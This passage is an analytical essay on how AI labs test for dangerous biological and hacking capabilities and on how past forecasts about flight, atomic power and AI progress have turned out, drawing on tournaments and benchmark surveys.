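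Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed the tests that eight AI companies had reported. They found that a low score is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but a high score is hard to interpret. Most tests leave out practical laboratory skill and access to equipment, which some experts consider the main obstacles to making a biological weapon. Ho and Berg concluded that the tests gave no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make a biological weapon, but that Anthropic was largely justified in activating its ASL-3 protections. Both conclusions can be right, because a precaution can be justified without strong evidence of the risk.

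By February 2026, Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. "Cannot rule out" may then be true of every new model, in which case it reflects the weakness of the tests more than anything about the model. The safeguards may still be worthwhile, as they are in the "no test yet" row of the table, but the company shouldn't present its failure to rule the ability out as new evidence of danger.

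Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act, but it conceded that its own uncertainty made for "a weak external case". The evidence was enough to justify spending its own money on a precaution, but not to convince others that the danger was real.

Harder tests can help, especially trials with people, but these trials are still rare. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists Anthropic as the only one of seven companies to report one, although Ho and Berg mention an earlier trial for Meta's Llama 3. The trial for Opus 4 was also limited, because participants only wrote plans. Its threshold for significant added risk was five times the internet-only score of 25%, which Ho and Berg point out would be 125%. If scores could not exceed 100%, no model could have reached that threshold, and the trial could only have ruled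 out that level of risk for Opus 4 or left the question open.

Trials in real laboratories would address the doubts about practical skill. Anthropic supported a large one, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. They can also overstate or understate the risk, because volunteers may get equipment that a criminal would struggle to obtain but may also have less time and determination.

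Hacking ability is much easier to test. A working attack on a well-protected browser proves that the capability exists, and experts can safely produce one on their own computers. Nobody can ethically run the corresponding test for a pandemic weapon. This helps explain why OpenAI settled the question about Astra in less than four weeks, while Anthropic still found the biological evidence ambiguous nine months after it released Opus 4.

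### Companies as judges of their own evidence

Ho and Berg note that companies have a reason to test or report too little, since finding a dangerous ability brings extra work and restrictions. They also found that many published test descriptions gave too little detail for outsiders to judge the tests. Some secrecy is justified because details could help an attacker, but that doesn't explain why a company would leave out a test's highest possible score.

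Companies have brought in outsiders for parts of the work. Deloitte graded Anthropic's trial, the nonprofit SecureBio designed several of the biological tests, and the US National Nuclear Security Administration tests Claude for nuclear risks. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI in *Risky Business* for classifying ChatGPT Agent as High without definitive evidence. But a contractor that grades one test doesn't decide whether the model is safe to release, and NTI's praise for OpenAI's published decision was not an audit of the evidence behind it.

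Anthropic's February 2026 policy revision goes somewhat further. The company now publishes regular reports on the overall risk from its models, and in certain circumstances outside experts must review these reports with little or nothing blacked out. But Anthropic chooses the reviewers, and it said at the time that its current models did not yet require a review. The first model assessed under the new policy was Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 2*, a summary of part of that model's system card, Anthropic also puts less emphasis on whether a model is strictly ruled in or out.

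The revision also weakened Anthropic's original commitment, described in GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. The new version separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit unconditionally to following the recommendations alone. The cost rule helps explain this change. ASL-3 was affordable, but the strictest security that Anthropic considered for later models is "currently not possible", according to a RAND report it quotes. A promise to act on any unresolved doubt may be very hard to keep when the only adequate response is to stop.

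Outside checks would be most valuable when a company rules out an ability, because that judgement attracts the least attention. If the company is wrong, it may release a dangerous model without protection, and most of the harm would fall on other people. If it wrongly says that it cannot rule out the ability, it loses roughly the cost of an unnecessary safeguard.

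## How forecasts about AI and other technologies have turned out

A company that rules out a dangerous ability is predicting what people will be unable to do with its model. People have made such predictions about machines for well over a century. In arguments about AI, people often cite a few of the worst, usually to warn against ever saying that something cannot be done.

### Newcomb on flight and Rutherford on atomic power

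The astronomer Simon Newcomb published an article about flying machines in October 1903, about eight weeks before the Wright brothers flew. He thought the twentieth century might well discover forces that would carry people between continents faster than any bird, but he doubted that anyone could do it with what was then available, meaning steel, cloth and wire moved by electricity or steam. People often leave out the first part and retell the article as a claim that flight was impossible. The Wrights used a petrol engine, which Newcomb had not considered, but such engines already powered cars, so the omission does little to excuse his forecast.

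One of Newcomb's arguments was that doubling every dimension of a flying machine increases its weight eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so each square foot of wing has to support twice the weight. This is correct, but lift also grows with the square of speed, so the larger machine can stay up by flying about 1.4 times as fast. That takes roughly 11 times the power for eight times the weight. Larger machines therefore needed engines that were lighter for their power, and engineers were already building them.

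In 1908, Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in 1903, 48 years earlier than he had predicted. Wilbur knew the problem as well as anyone alive, but he had no proof that flight was impossible.

The other stock example comes from Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus. In September 1933 he told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". He was right about the process physicists used at the time, which was to split nuclei by firing protons at them. A nucleus that broke up released much more energy than the proton had carried, but nearly all the protons missed, so the experiment as a whole used far more energy than it produced.

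The physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of the speech and looked for a process that the argument didn't cover. Neutrons, discovered the year before, have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could set off two more, and about 80 rounds of doubling would split all the atoms in a kilogram of uranium. Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 without knowing of any element that behaved this way. He tested several elements without success, and in December 1938 he told the British Admiralty, which held the patent, that there was no point in keeping it. Within weeks he learned that chemists in Berlin had split uranium. A reactor in Chicago sustained a chain reaction four years later.

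The AI researcher Stuart Russell and others use this story to show how quickly an expert's "never" can fail, and it does show that, since Szilard found the gap in Rutherford's argument almost at once. But he still had no working method, and after five years of looking for one he was ready to give up. Anyone who had concluded from the gap alone that atomic power was coming soon would have been right mainly because uranium happens to have the necessary property.

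### Correct verdicts that nobody retells

Stories like these don't show how often experts are wrong when they call something impossible, because people are more likely to retell the mistakes. Suppose experts declare 100 things impossible and are wrong about 10 of them. If people retell half of the mistakes but only one in a hundred of the correct verdicts, about 85% of the retold verdicts will be wrong, even though the experts were right 90% of the time.

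Some judgments that something is impossible have been right even though they were made before there was a proof. In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual motion machines or attempts to square the circle (construct a square with the same area as a circle using only a ruler and compasses). Physicists did not establish the conservation of energy until the 1840s, and the proof that squaring the circle is impossible came in 1882. The Academy had some arguments, but it also relied on a long run of failures by people who would have quickly publicized a success. Few people cite this example in debates about AI.

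### Predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012

A collection of predictions gives better evidence than famous anecdotes. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, used a collection of 257 AI predictions that two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had assembled by searching the online literature. Ninety-five of the predictions gave a date for AI comparable to a human.

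Published predictions of when human-level AI would arrive looked little better than random guesses. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts' predictions and 27 for non-experts'. Over a third of all the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and those whose dates had already passed showed the same pattern. These predictions may not represent what most researchers thought, since people with striking views have more reason to publish them, but they are what anyone consulting the literature would have found.

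Armstrong and colleagues think we should expect this, given research on expertise. Experts tend to judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. Someone who predicts human-level AI does it once or twice and may wait decades for the answer.

They then examined five well-known predictions in detail. One was the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name. It started from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence "can in principle be so precisely described" that a machine could simulate it. The organisers thought that ten carefully chosen people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as using language and forming concepts.

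The conjecture may well be true, but it did not support the schedule. The organisers actually based the schedule on their own successes. They had solved hard problems by building simple models and then improving them, and computers could already do calculations that only highly skilled people had managed before. Nobody yet had reason to think that understanding an English sentence would be harder for a computer than advanced arithmetic. One warning sign was that a leading computer of the time, the IBM 701, had only about nine kilobytes of memory. If such a machine could do what a brain does, most of the brain's activity had to be unnecessary.

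The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI research in a 1965 paper, *Alchemy and AI*. Dreyfus had no background in computing, and Armstrong and colleagues say that a reader in 1965 would have had good reason to trust the Dartmouth group instead. Yet Dreyfus was right that optimism about AI would fade, that ambiguity in language would be a serious obstacle, and that people rely heavily on context and unconscious processes to recognise things.

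Dreyfus went wrong when he went further and wrote that the limit of what computers could do might be near, and that nothing could then be done directly towards building intelligent machines. Two years later a chess program beat him. He based his successful forecasts on a pattern he had seen several times, in which early results led to grand claims and then to unexpected difficulty. In the unsuccessful one, he treated difficulties that nobody knew how to overcome as a limit on digital computers in general.

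An argument can imply a forecast even if it wasn't meant as one. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that a computer could behave exactly like a person and still understand nothing. Armstrong and colleagues drew a testable idea from the intuition behind this argument, that a project using brain-like components should be more likely to succeed than one using ordinary computers. In 2014 they said it was too early to judge. Since then, developers have built the most capable systems on ordinary digital chips, which counts against the idea, although the neural networks that run on those chips are loosely inspired by the brain.

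Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who in 1999 described the world of 2009 in detail, had the best record of the five. Nine volunteers checked 172 of his statements, allowing two extra years for them to come true. They judged 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false, and could not classify the rest. This is better than it sounds, because many of the statements were specific. Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned gave much higher scores, including one that counted 102 of 108 predictions as correct.

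Kurzweil made his forecasts mostly by extending trends in computing such as Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Armstrong and colleagues regard this method as much sounder than his personal judgement. But they trust Moore's law partly because nobody agrees on why it works, which makes it hard to imagine what would break it. This argument from ignorance is as weak here as it is for scaling laws.

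They also distinguished goals that need only hard work from goals that need a new insight, which they considered much harder to predict. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, and it is still unclear which kind of goal that was, even after the 2026 proof.

### Optimists who gave dates

In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but it took about 40. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do, but by 1985 they could do very little of it.

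In November 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though it might take ten. By 2025, regulators had approved hundreds of AI programs for reading scans, and American hospitals were offering a record number of training places in radiology. That year, Hinton told the New York Times that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

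Carmakers made similar promises. In 2016 Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and Ford said it would be running taxis without steering wheels by 2021. Ford still had not done so when it closed its driverless-car partner in 2022. Waymo, which began as a Google project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020. By spring 2025 it was providing about 250,000 paid rides a week, but in only a few cities.

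All of these people had working demonstrations, not just the lack of a known barrier. Simon had programs that proved theorems, Hinton had networks that recognised images, and the carmakers had prototypes that could drive. A working demonstration is much better evidence than a gap in theory, but they underestimated how much harder the remaining cases would be. Their failed forecasts are well known because the people who made them are famous, so, like Newcomb's and Rutherford's, they are not a fair sample.

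### Forecasts that somebody scored

Since 2021, several groups have asked many people for numerical forecasts about AI and then checked the results. Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at Berkeley, commissioned some of the first. One question was about MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions, on which the best model at the time scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected the best score to reach 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. At the end of June 2022, Google announced Minerva, a model that scored 50.3%. The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, but they slightly overestimated progress on making image classifiers resist deliberate tampering.

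The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was broader. Its 169 participants, superforecasters and specialists in fields such as AI and nuclear weapons, made forecasts on 172 questions, and the outcomes of 38 are now known. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability each group assigned to what happened in AI.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
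|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters expected too little progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The four outcomes all depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. If they had been independent, the experts would have given the whole set about 65 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, so the superforecasters' mistake was specific to AI.

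The forecasters in AI Digest's survey for 2025 did better. According to Epoch AI, most of the 421 respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts, and half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. The table compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
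|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Some forecasters had an advantage because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, raising the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that 275 of the ranked forecasters answered after the announcement. Still, the overall result is impressive for a year in which scores rose so much.

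These people's accuracy over one year is not evidence that they were also right about 2030, although AI Futures Project notes that a naive reading would suggest it. Respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as well as those who expected it sooner. In the 2022 tournament, correlations between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were also close to zero.

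The expert panel that forecast the Millennium Prize Problems has been less accurate on benchmarks. In late 2025 its median expert expected AI to solve 33% of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The forecast appears to have been off by five years, though the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. Before that, the four best models had solved one problem each, and two of them had solved the same one.

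In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the length of the longest tasks, as measured by METR, that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey began. Three days before it closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, so the public's forecast for December was already too low.

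The experts' forecast has probably failed too. If the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported applies at 80% success, the 80% horizon would have grown from 3.1 hours in early May to more than ten hours by late November. But the measure is uncertain. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) says that other reasonable curves would raise recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100%. With a different curve, the result published in May could have been over six hours, so whether the forecasters were nearly right or far too cautious would depend only on the curve used.

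### Whether people can beat a trend line

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple methods, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of many people's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts. There was some weak evidence that it beat the no-change method, but it did not beat the trend method. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the simple methods did well partly because many questions concerned slow changes or unlikely events that didn't happen. The tournament's questions therefore suited these methods better than questions about AI alone would.

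In AI, extrapolating past trends has sometimes predicted progress better than plausible arguments for a sudden change. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, describes arguments for very fast progress in 2025 that had seemed reasonably compelling. Companies were greatly increasing reinforcement learning and starting much larger training runs, so models might have had a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon less than a third as long. The horizon had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, faster than the long-run rate of every 210 days, but it had not jumped as the arguments had suggested.

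Extrapolating a trend can also produce a badly wrong forecast. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who created the MATH benchmark in 2021, extended the scores of existing models and calculated that a model would need about 10³⁵ weights to reach 40%. A year later, Google's Minerva passed 50% with 5.4 × 10¹¹ weights. The trend described only the effect of making models larger, but Google also trained Minerva further on scientific and mathematical text, had it write out its reasoning, and took the most common of many answers. Hendrycks and colleagues had rightly said that new methods would probably be necessary, but someone who used their figure to judge when AI would do mathematics would have expected it much later than it happened.

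Something similar happened in 2026 with models that answer without writing out any reasoning. Using data from 2019 to April 2026, researchers predicted that such models' 50% horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) then put Astra's horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, most likely between 15 and 40 minutes. There was no sign of this jump in the previous seven years of data, which had been fairly steady.

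Forecasters can also overreact when they find that they were wrong. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest 50% time horizon any AI model would have at the end of the year. The longest at the time was about five hours. Extrapolating the long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours, and Cotra raised this to 24, with a likely range of 15 to 40, because progress might have sped up. In February, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the year-end figure would be over 100 hours.

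Kinniment and colleagues' best figure in November was 27 hours, close to the 24-hour forecast that Cotra had abandoned. The comparison isn't exact, because they used new, harder tasks and Cotra had in mind tasks like the old ones. The February result deserved less weight than it seemed to. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR's old suite had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours on that suite were unreliable. A forecaster who revised in proportion to the evidence would have moved up from 24 hours, but perhaps not by a factor of four.

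### Errors about ability and errors about use

Many failed forecasts, including Hinton's about radiologists, combine a claim about what a machine will be able to do with a claim about what people will do with it. A program may read one kind of scan better than a radiologist, but a hospital also has to buy it, fit it into its routines and accept responsibility for its mistakes, and radiologists do other work. An argument about whether AI can read scans would therefore not have settled how many radiologists a country should train.

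Forecasts of how much a technology will be used have been both too low and too high. Participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI but overestimated green technology. Experts forecast that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters forecast 0.32 million. The actual figure was about 0.01 million. Engineers had already built machines that could do this, so nobody doubted that it was possible. The forecasters misjudged how many such machines people would build and pay for.

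Forecasters underestimated how fast AI companies would find paying customers. The AI Digest forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annual revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Many had assumed that revenue would double or triple, but Epoch AI estimates that it grew about 4.8 times. The same forecasters overestimated public concern about technology. They expected 2% of Americans to name it as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

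Some questions about AI capability are partly about people's decisions. In the survey, the median forecaster gave a 30% probability that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, and OpenAI did raise it. Epoch AI concludes that forecasters had underestimated how much models could help non-experts. But OpenAI first applied the high rating as a precaution, so the forecasters may have misjudged the models, or only how cautious the company would be.

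The gap between ability and use also makes it hard to score forecasts that are still open. *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research within about two years. In November 2026, some of its writers compared it with METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, mostly because of AI. They concluded that AI's contribution to progress was five months ahead of the scenario (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Eleven days later, Naam compared the scenario with the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time in real work at OpenAI and Google. By that measure, the scenario's figures were more than 110 times too high.

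Both comparisons could be accurate, because AI might speed up research greatly by doing enormous numbers of short tasks that people then combine. METR's estimate is rough, since METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and Naam's figures depend on how each company defines a task. Until someone says which measure matters most, the scenario's defenders and critics can both claim that events support them.

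### The missing comparison between kinds of argument

Few collections of forecasts record the reason for each forecast and then score it, so it is hard to tell how well arguments from theory predict what AI can do. Armstrong and colleagues sort predictions by method, including causal models, trends, philosophical arguments and expert judgement, but they don't report how accurate each method was across the 257 predictions. Their five case studies are too few to show this, and several mix methods. Dreyfus, for example, used philosophy for some claims and the field's history for others.

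Epoch AI came closer by reading the explanations from the few dozen AI Digest forecasters who gave them. The median forecast was most clearly too low on Cybench, where some respondents had noted that the test was hard but hadn't extended the trend in scores, and others had expected companies to hide good results. On SWE-bench Verified, the median was too high even though Epoch AI considers all the arguments people gave broadly right. They had argued that such problems suited reasoning models, that companies were competing over this test, and that scores usually rise quickly once they begin to climb. Epoch AI can't fully explain why the score stopped at about 81%.

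No published study seems to score AI forecasts by whether they relied on a theorem, a missing explanation, a trend or a working example. The expert panel collects written reasons with its forecasts, so somebody could do this as more of its questions reach their dates. If forecasts based on trends were right 60% of the time and those based on theory 40%, a study would need about 95 independent forecasts of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The 2022 tournament has produced 38 answers so far on all subjects combined, and its answers about AI are far from independent.
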